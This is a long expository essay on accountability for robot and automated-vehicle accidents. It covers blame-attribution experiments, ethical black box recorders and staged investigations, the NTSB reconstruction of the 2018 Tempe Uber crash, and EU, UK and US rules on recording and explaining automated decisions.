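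Of the 190 participants included in this part of the analysis, 69 (36%) had assigned some fault to the AI. Three of them gave identical first answers about a leaked manuscript but redistributed the AI's 15% quite differently:

| Answer | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer from all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
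| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law reduced their compensation in proportion to their share of the fault, they could recover $90,000 after the first of these second answers but only $75,000 after the last.

Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. If the deployer should absorb all the AI's fault, a, the leakage is the combined increase in the victim's and user's shares:

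`L = Δ_victim + Δ_user = a − Δ_deployer`

By this measure, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. The other measure assumes that jurors would scale up the three remaining shares to total 100%, as the participant with the 12% answer did. By that measure, blame leaked in only 26 of 95 answers. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively redirect blame, but a victim loses money whether or not they do.

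The experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing that the AI was excluded, so some of the changes may only reflect inconsistent answers. The cases involved no robots, and the experiment did not vary whether the AI explained itself. But if a robot's explanation made people blame the robot, this result suggests that part of that blame could end up with the patient.

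### Testing the effect of explanations

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha later tested whether explanations change blame, in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). In their first experiment, 209 people read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant called Taylor. For one group, the system gave no reason. For another, it said Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and for a third, it said Taylor was rejected for being a woman. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI system, its developer and the company using it deserved.

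The ordinary explanation did not significantly change how much blame anyone received. The discriminatory one increased blame on the developer and the company but not on the AI. Differences between the three groups accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame on the developer and 8% for the company. A second experiment, with 406 participants, used a hospital's AI system that classified a patient with heart attack symptoms as non-critical. A discriminatory explanation again increased blame on the developer, while blame on the hospital depended more on whether the patient died.

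In these results, simply having an explanation did not direct blame to humans, as some people hope, or to machines, as others fear. The discriminatory explanation did work as an accountability mechanism should, because it exposed wrongdoing and led people to blame humans more. But a real company probably would not let its software give an explanation that so plainly revealed illegal discrimination.

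The experiments were large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones. They also did not measure how much blame participants thought Taylor deserved, so they did not test the prediction that explanations shift blame to the people affected. The paper cites an earlier study in which a machine's explanation of its mistake reduced blame on its users, which would help an innocent nurse. None of these results shows whether an explanation helps people blame the right party. Testing that would require cases with a known cause, like the four versions of the dropped glass.

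Research on robots has focused more on trust than on blame. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 participants, in which robots broke one norm to follow another. Justifications that appealed to norms and values reduced moral disapproval and restored trust more than explanations that only gave the reason for the action. They did so even among people who disagreed with what the robot had done. Restoring trust is useful for a robot that has to work with people afterwards, but an investigator might well worry that a good justification makes people more lenient.

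A justification also has to be plausible coming from the speaker. In a 2026 experiment by Vonasch and co-authors, a robot offered people a cookie and $2, and justified the generous offer by saying it had eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible from a robot, trusted it less and accepted the offer less often. But a robot's real reason for a decision may sound just as implausible.

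Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared two explanations for the same accident. Forty-four students, mostly Dutch, carried out two virtual military missions behind either a four-legged robot or a human soldier. Their guide was supposed to detect explosives, but one went off a few metres ahead of them. On one mission the guide then said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." On the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot. The students rated their guide from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence (acting in their interest) and integrity:

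| Explanation and rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Blaming a weak sensor restored perceived benevolence and integrity almost completely, while citing a deliberate choice left perceived benevolence lower than before the explanation. Kox and colleagues found no difference between the human and the robot, but with only 22 students in each group, they could easily have missed one. Every student heard an explanation on both missions, so some of the recovery may have come from the uneventful minutes after the explosion, though this would not explain why the two explanations had such different effects.

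This gives manufacturers an incentive to describe choices as errors. If a care robot dropped the glass because its designers had put speed ahead of a secure grip, saying "my sensor was too weak" would probably preserve more of the patient's trust than admitting that choice. The company would most need to justify the design choice, so a forum would have to check the robot's stated reason against evidence that the company could not reword.

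## Reconstructing a robot accident from its records

Evidence of that kind would have to come from a record the robot made at the time. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They argued that this recorder would be critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so an essential part of establishing accountability. They called it an "ethical black box" because they thought it would be unethical not to have one. In *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield (2019) added that the law should require the recorder, because without it finding out what a robot was doing just before an accident is "more or less impossible".

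### What the recorder would store

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) lists what a recorder should store on Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. The list includes samples of images and sound, the movements the software ordered, the joint positions that resulted, and the high-level decisions of the robot's AI. For spoken commands, the recorder would ideally keep both the sound and the text that the speech recogniser produced. If the robot failed to obey "stop", an investigator could then tell whether it had misheard the word or had recognised it and kept going.

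A first draft of an open standard followed from Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. The recorder's memory contains three kinds of record:

- A single "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details.
- A single "data data" record gives the number of stored records and the times of the oldest and newest.
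- Many "robot data" records describe what the robot sensed and did. Once the memory is full, each new one overwrites the oldest.

Every record has a date, a time and a checksum, a short code computed from the record's contents and used to detect accidental damage. In the draft's example, six of a small wheeled robot's eight infrared sensors read 0.05, and the other two read 0.23 and 0.15. The record also contains the wheel angles, decision code 0020 and the reason "obstacle detected". The robot was turning left to avoid something on its right.

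An investigator would need the manufacturer's help to read that record, because each manufacturer or operator chooses its own decision codes. The decision field is also optional, like nearly everything else in the robot data, and the reason can be blank even when the field is there. A recorder could therefore meet the draft standard without storing any decisions. The checksum gives little protection against tampering, since anyone who altered a record could compute a new checksum. In *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022), Winfield called the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and its format.

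Under the suggested timing, the recorder would store movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten, and commands when they occur. This suits a slow robot in a living room, but a car at 45 mph travels about 130 feet in two seconds.

Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. This is sensible, but Winfield and colleagues also want the record to help a robot answer "Why did you just do that?", and they acknowledge that a robot that read its own recorder would break the one-way rule. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues plan to add software that turns the record into simple spoken explanations. They warn that investigators should not treat the robot's account as neutral, and that the recorder improves safety only as part of an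 investigation by people.

### From a record to a cause

The 2020 framework illustrates such an investigation with a fictional case. Rose, who lives alone with a care robot, climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and falls. The robot doesn't raise the alarm, and a neighbour eventually finds her on the floor.

The recorder shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the flat's central hub, had asked aloud for help with this, and was getting bad data from its sensors. It cannot show what damaged the sensors, but the likely cause is disinfectant, which the cleaner mentions using to wipe the robot every week.

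The investigators then use why-because analysis, in which they check whether each event would have happened without an earlier one and build a graph of causes from the results. The graph shows that the robot did not cause Rose's fall. It also shows that repairing the sensors would not have been enough, because the robot could not have sent an alarm without the hub. The investigators' main recommendation is therefore a backup connection through the mobile phone network.

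*Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) used a similar story to practise collecting testimony. Twenty-two people with no robotics degree played the neighbour over video calls, decided what to do, and then described what they had seen.

### Three staged accidents

The same research project, RoboTIPS, tested the recorder in three mock investigations. In July 2022, volunteers acted out an accident with a Pepper care robot, and two investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in it. In June 2023, investigators examined why a girl's robot dog had distressed her, and found that a software virus had changed its behaviour. The team staged only the investigation that time, not the incident, for ethical and practical reasons.

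*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the third case in detail. In a mock warehouse, a worker called Paul wore a powered exoskeleton to help him lift boxes. He got into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Mike said Paul had pushed him, which Paul denied. Paul then went back to lifting boxes alone, against his manager's advice, and a box fell on his face. He said the exoskeleton had stopped responding, but the manager thought he had been too upset to control it.

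The recorder stored 12 values once a second, including signals from Paul's arm muscles and the position of each elbow joint. The record showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike. But an unplanned fault that day had kept the muscle signals out of the record, so the investigators had little confidence in this conclusion. One reading per second could also miss a quick shove.

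They were much more confident about the second accident. All the values went to zero when Paul fell, which they took to mean that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had in fact disconnected it. Winfield and colleagues call this evidence "clear and unambiguous", but also report that a broken recorder could produce the same zeros. They suggest adding a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is on and working. This would help only if the heartbeat survived faults that wiped out the other readings.

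The investigators recommended technical changes, such as a fail-safe to stop the exoskeleton from freezing under load, and stricter rules about working unsupervised. They found the data hard to interpret and wanted a tool that could plot it or play it back. In hindsight, they would have read the data before the interviews so that they could ask better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and still mislead, because it records only part of what happened.

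One advantage of staging accidents is that the organisers know the right answer. But nobody investigated the same accidents without a recorder, so the trials do not show how much it helped. Paul's testimony already pointed to a fault in the exoskeleton. The investigators were also less independent than the project had intended. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) set out a plan to keep the project's researchers off the investigating team, but Carl Macrae, one of the paper's co-authors, led the 2024 investigation.

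### Tempe, second by second

In a real investigation of a death in Tempe, Arizona, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had much richer records. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car hit a 49-year-old woman, whom KPBS (2019) named as Elaine Herzberg. She was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, with one human operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

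The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the software predicted where an object would go. The software first classified the object, and most classes had a typical goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. The software then predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

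The car's log shows what this did to the predictions about Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
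| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg early and kept tracking her, but the software never predicted that she would cross in front of the car. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the history that showed her moving sideways. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software assumed her goal was to travel along the lane. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it continuously tracked someone as a pedestrian.

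At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm alerted the operator when it began.

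After the delay, the software checked whether it could still avoid the collision within its braking limit of 7 m/s². It could not, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

The one-second delay was probably not the decisive fault, though. The software also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, to 5 m/s³. Starting from no braking, the time it needed to reach its own maximum was:

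`7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds`

After 4.4 seconds of bad predictions, only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that even if the car had started braking at that point, it would have hit Herzberg at 30 mph or more.

### The operator and the company

Video from inside the car shows that the operator was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She told investigators she had been using the tablet connected to the driving software. The tablet's data showed no such activity, and records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

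Another recording, the video from the forward-facing camera, could have misled the investigators in the operator's favour, because Herzberg becomes visible in it only about 2 seconds before the impact. But when investigators visited the road at the same time of night, they found it considerably brighter than it looks in the video. A police officer driving the car slowly could see a stand-in for Herzberg 637 feet before the point of impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

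The investigators also looked at decisions Uber had made before the trip. About five months earlier, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It rarely checked the videos of its operators, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had ever reviewed this operator's. Yet Uber knew that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

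### One account for repair and responsibility

Most of the findings were useful both for repairing the system and for judging people's conduct:

| Finding | What Uber changed | What it says about responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The software discarded an object's history and did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks | It keeps the history and allows for such crossings | Uber trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, so it could have anticipated the risk |
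| The software delayed braking and would not brake hard just to soften an impact | It brakes without the delay, even if it cannot avoid the collision, and can build up force four times as fast | Uber relied on the operator to make up for these limits |
| Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving | Volvo's system stays on | Uber removed a safeguard without fully replacing it |
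| The operator was watching her phone | Each car has two operators, and a chime sounds if the driver looks away | The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause |
| Uber rarely checked on its operators | Supervisors receive reports of inattention, and Uber has a separate safety department | The NTSB named poor oversight as a contributing cause |

Simulations suggest that the technical changes mattered. Volvo modelled 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber reran the crash with its software from September 2018, which detected a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Both companies had an interest in these results. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and Uber tested its software on a crash its engineers had already studied.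 But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found on a closed course that a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly.

The finding most useful for repair differed from the one most damaging to anyone involved. For an engineer, the discarded history is probably the most important fault, because correcting it would have given the car several more seconds to respond. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and traced several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but they did not charge Uber.

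The NTSB's account is officially meant only to improve safety. The agency does not assign blame, and US law bars its accident reports from civil lawsuits for damages. Winfield and colleagues explain that aviation investigators keep safety inquiries separate from blame so that staff will speak openly about mistakes. This separation complicates the argument that a recorder is essential for establishing responsibility. The same data could support both kinds of inquiry, but engineers might be less willing to help investigators interpret it if they expected their explanations to be used in court.

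### When the manufacturer holds the record

Most of what the NTSB learned about the software came from Uber, which supplied the data and, at the agency's request, a playback of the sensor readings. Investigators could partly check this against data from the Volvo's own recording modules, and the two sets of data agreed about the car's movements. But the Volvo's modules contained nothing about how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the NTSB had to rely on Uber for that information while examining the company's conduct.

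In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise employees knew about the dragging when they met state regulators the next day, but they did not mention it. They played a video of the crash, and Cruise and the regulators later disagreed about whether it had included the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits that month. In 2024, the company admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

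*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a 2019 crash in Florida in which a Tesla using the company's Autopilot system killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding data about the crash, and their expert recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding anything. In August 2025, a jury assigned the company 33% of the fault for the crash.

A recorder that used a standard format could make such disputes easier to settle if investigators could get a copy of its data without going through the manufacturer. They would still need to know what the manufacturer's decision codes meant. The owner of a care robot is in a weaker position than the NTSB. Winfield points out that Rose's family would be "totally reliant on the goodwill of the robot manufacturer", which might not even have the tools to investigate.

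### What the record leaves out

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicts that a record of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This is plausible for explicit reasoning like the Baxter's. It is much less plausible for a neural network that recognises objects, because a record of the network's inputs and outputs shows that it made a mistake but not why.

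The Tempe investigation had a similar limit. The log shows how Herzberg's classification changed, but the NTSB does not explain why the software took her for a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. It says only that identifying objects is a challenge for any automated driving system. Uber could still make a useful repair without that explanation, by having the software keep an object's history so that a wrong classification did less harm.

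Replaying the decision might reveal more, but only with the software that was running at the time. The NTSB noted the exact version in the Tempe car, 2018.071.3pl. The draft standard for the ethical black box makes the robot's version number optional. One compressed image every ten seconds would also not be enough to repeat what the network did. A full replay would require a recorder with far more storage.

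It would also intrude more on people's privacy. Even at one image every ten seconds, a home robot would take 8,640 photographs a day, and the draft standard allows sound recordings as well. An exoskeleton's recorder collects data about its wearer's body. Overwriting old records limits how much the recorder holds, but it can destroy evidence. An aircraft's recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. If Rose's robot had kept only 30 seconds, it would have overwritten the record of her fall long before the neighbour arrived.

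## What the law requires robot makers to record and explain

The law partly determines how long a robot's records last and who can see them. Most of the relevant rules are European, and they create four duties that are easy to confuse: keeping records, disclosing evidence, informing users and explaining individual decisions. A company could keep complete records, give them to a court and supply a good manual without ever telling an injured person why its robot acted as it did.

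The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements for most industrial robots. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), governs compensation for harm from defective products. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed and rearranged much of that act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people some rights over automated decisions.

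As of December 2026, the main duties and dates are:

| Duty | Rule | Who has the duty | What it covers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records | Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer | Safety decisions of machines with "self-evolving" behaviour | 20 January 2027 |
| Inform users | Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer | Remaining risks of any machine, and planned actions of some autonomous ones | 20 January 2027 |
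| Keep records and inform users | AI Act requirements, once the Commission adds them to the Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer | Machines with high-risk AI | By 2 August 2028 |
| Disclose evidence | Product Liability Directive | Defendant, usually the manufacturer | Products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 | 9 December 2026 |
| Explain a decision | GDPR | Organisation in control of the personal data | Fully automated decisions about a person | 25 May 2018 |
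| Explain a decision | AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the AI system | Decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring | 2 August 2026, but perhaps unusable until 2 December 2027 |

### Records for the authorities

Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" must record data on how its safety software makes decisions and keep it for a year. Suppose a warehouse robot uses a neural network to detect people and stop its arm. The rule would cover the network's decisions about whether someone was in the way, but probably not the robot's choice of which box to fetch or which aisle to use. The record might therefore show that the robot failed to detect a person without showing why the robot was in that aisle.

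The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly fits a robot that keeps learning in the warehouse, but it may not fit one whose network the manufacturer trained once and then left unchanged. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid the duty could argue that it doesn't.

The regulation also doesn't specify how much detail to record. A list of entries such as "no person detected" might be enough, although it would give no reasons. Unlike Winfield and colleagues' transparency scale, the regulation doesn't distinguish between recording decisions and recording the reasons for them.

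Manufacturers must keep these data "exclusively" to show that the machine meets the safety requirements if a national authority makes a reasoned request. This rule gives an injured worker no right to them. The same restriction applies to a log of interventions and safety software versions, which must remain available for five years after each upload. The machine must also be able to identify its current safety software at any time, which would help anyone investigating an accident.

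The regulation excludes motor vehicles, military machines and many household appliances, so a company selling a home robot may not have to keep any of these records.

### Telling operators what the robot will do

Manufacturers must inform users of any risks that remain after they have made a machine as safe as they can. Normally a manual can do this. For some autonomous machines, the Machinery Regulation also requires that, where relevant, the machine communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why".

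This requirement is the closest the regulation comes to making a robot explain itself. The Baxter's statement that it has to move the blue block to reach the orange one would fit it well. But it covers only planned actions, so it does not entitle anyone to an explanation after an accident. It appears under ergonomics, which aims to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. The text also does not require the stated reason to reflect how the robot actually made its decision. A fluent but misleading reasoning trace might therefore satisfy an inspector who checked only whether operators understood it.

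An "operator" is anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. Someone who only walks past is an "exposed person", and the robot does not have to communicate its planned actions to them.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

High-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* says the logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation. A log can do all this without explaining why the events happened.

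Article 13 of the act requires AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must describe features that help explain the output "where applicable". That qualification makes it doubtful that a manufacturer must add such a feature to a system that lacks one.

These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

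The omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which most of the act applies directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. These must reflect the act's rules on logging, information for deployers, quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

The list leaves out the deployer's own duties in Article 26, which requires an employer to tell workers before using a high-risk AI system in their workplace and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It also leaves out the right to an explanation in Article 86. A robot's manufacturer will therefore face more duties in 2028, but the omnibus does not require the Commission to create matching duties for the warehouse that uses the robot.

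### Evidence for someone seeking compensation

Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive counts software as a product. It works through national laws, which member states must bring into force by 9 December 2026, so the exact procedure may differ between countries.

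Once a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. If a robot's record contained only "decision code 0020", a court could presumably make the manufacturer explain what the code means.

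This duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the robot never recorded its reasons, the manufacturer has none to disclose, and the directive doesn't require it to run experiments like those Cercola and colleagues used to find out why a driving model failed to brake. Claimants and manufacturers may also disagree about whether the manufacturer must disclose safety data that it keeps "exclusively" for the authorities. The directive makes no exception for such data, so a claimant has a good argument for disclosure, but the two rules are too new for courts to have settled the matter.

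The directive makes up for some of this missing evidence by changing what the claimant has to prove. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm

If a case is so technically complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or its link to the injury, the court must presume whichever of these the claimant has shown to be likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

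A robot whose actions nobody can explain is a legal risk for its manufacturer. To rebut a legal presumption against it, the company would probably want to show what the robot detected and why it moved. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to build robots that record their decisions well, but also a reason to present the most favourable explanation.

### What counts as an adequate explanation

The clearest European ruling on explanations, C-203/22, concerned a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An operator in Austria refused a customer the contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer's credit as insufficient, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

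The Court held that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Supplying the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

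This is a sensible standard for robots too. The words "actually applied" should rule out explanations that don't reflect how the robot made its decision, and a list of a neural network's weights would be no more acceptable as an explanation than an algorithm. Telling someone how different data would have changed the result is similar to Krarup and colleagues' comparisons of plans.

However, the judgment interprets data protection law. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. A credit refusal easily fits. A robot arm that hits somebody also affects them significantly, and its cameras may have processed their image, but it seems a stretch to call the movement a decision about that person.

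The AI Act provision set out in the European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person ask a deployer to explain an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when a human made the final decision, provided it was based mainly on the system's output, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*.

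Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026 (Sozialministerium (2025)). The Digital Omnibus kept this date but postponed until December 2027 the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. Until then, a deployer could argue that no system yet qualifies.

### Recorders in automated vehicles

Separate rules apply to cars. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. Each car must have a recorder that stores when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Where appropriate, the recorder also stores a reason, but only as a category, such as a system failure or the driver turning the wheel. In the Tempe crash, such a record could have shown whether the automated system was on, but it would not have shown that the software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg.

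American federal rules do not require manufacturers to fit an event data recorder, but any recorder they do fit must store certain data, including speed and braking. A December 2024 amendment increased the required recording time before a crash from 5 seconds to 20. In 2021, the federal road safety agency also ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving to the government, though not to the people injured. California requires autonomous vehicles to store their sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and manufacturers must keep the data for three years. Experts could use this record to investigate a bad decision, but the law does not require the car to record a reason for it.

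Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows ministers to require companies to collect and share data as a condition of authorising a self-driving car. A company commits an offence if it withholds or falsifies certain safety information, a rule that seems aimed at conduct like Cruise's. The act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to improve safety but do not assign blame. Much of the detail depends on later regulations. In June 2025, the government said it would implement the full act in the second half of 2027.

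### A warehouse robot injures a worker

Suppose a robot reaches the European market in February 2027 and a warehouse buys it. The robot keeps learning while it works, so the duty to record safety decisions applies. On 1 April, its arm swings into an aisle and breaks a worker's wrist, and the worker wants to know why the arm moved.

| Who has information | What the worker could obtain | Would this include the reason? |
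|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Images of the worker, through a GDPR request | No, though they might show what happened |
| Manufacturer | Relevant evidence, if a court orders disclosure | Only if the robot or an engineer recorded one |
| National safety authority | No automatic access, although the authority can request the safety data | Only if the data include it and the authority shares it |
| The robot | Its planned actions, if the worker counts as an operator | Perhaps before the movement, but not afterwards |

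The worker's best claim is probably against the manufacturer. The supplier of a faulty component is also liable, and so is the importer if the robot came from outside the European Union. The worker doesn't need to find out which of them made the mistake. The manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by showing that the warehouse was also at fault, but the court may reduce the compensation if the worker was. An explanation such as "the worker stepped into the arm's path" could therefore cost the worker money, so the worker's lawyer would want to check it against the camera images.

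The lawyer should also act quickly. The worker has three years to start a claim, from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. But the robot has to store its safety data for only one year. By April 2028, the most useful record could lawfully be gone, and a court can't order the manufacturer to disclose data it no longer has. The log of software versions would last longer, but it would show only which program was running. The worker could still rely on the presumptions, since an arm that swings into an aisle may well be an obvious malfunction.

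If the safety record is stored only on the robot, the warehouse has it and the manufacturer may not. The directive's disclosure rule applies to the defendant, in this case the manufacturer, so the worker might need a separate order under national law to get the record from the warehouse.

If this robot had reached the market in November 2026, the 1985 product liability directive would apply, which has no comparable rule on disclosure. The older machinery rules would not have required the robot to record its safety decisions either. The worker would depend on national court procedure and on whatever the manufacturer had chosen to record.

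None of these European rules obliges the manufacturer or the warehouse to tell the worker why the arm moved. National workplace safety law may require an investigation, depending on the country. Once the high-risk rules apply, however, Article 86 would entitle the worker to an explanation if the warehouse dismissed them on the advice of an AI system that rated staff performance.

### A standard that buyers can use

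A warehouse can ask for more than the law requires, such as robots that meet IEEE 7001, a voluntary transparency standard. Winfield and colleagues described an earlier draft of it. The final version sets separate levels from 0 to 5 for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts, so a robot can score well for investigators but badly for the people who work beside it.

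For users, level 1 requires little more than a good manual, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, a user can ask for a brief explanation of what the robot has just done. At level 4, the user can also ask what it would do in a given situation. At level 5, the robot explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

A warehouse could make level 3 for users and the level for investigators that requires a record of reasons conditions of purchase. The injured worker would not be a party to that contract, but the robot would have recorded a reason for moving its arm, and a court could order the manufacturer to disclose the record if the manufacturer had a copy.
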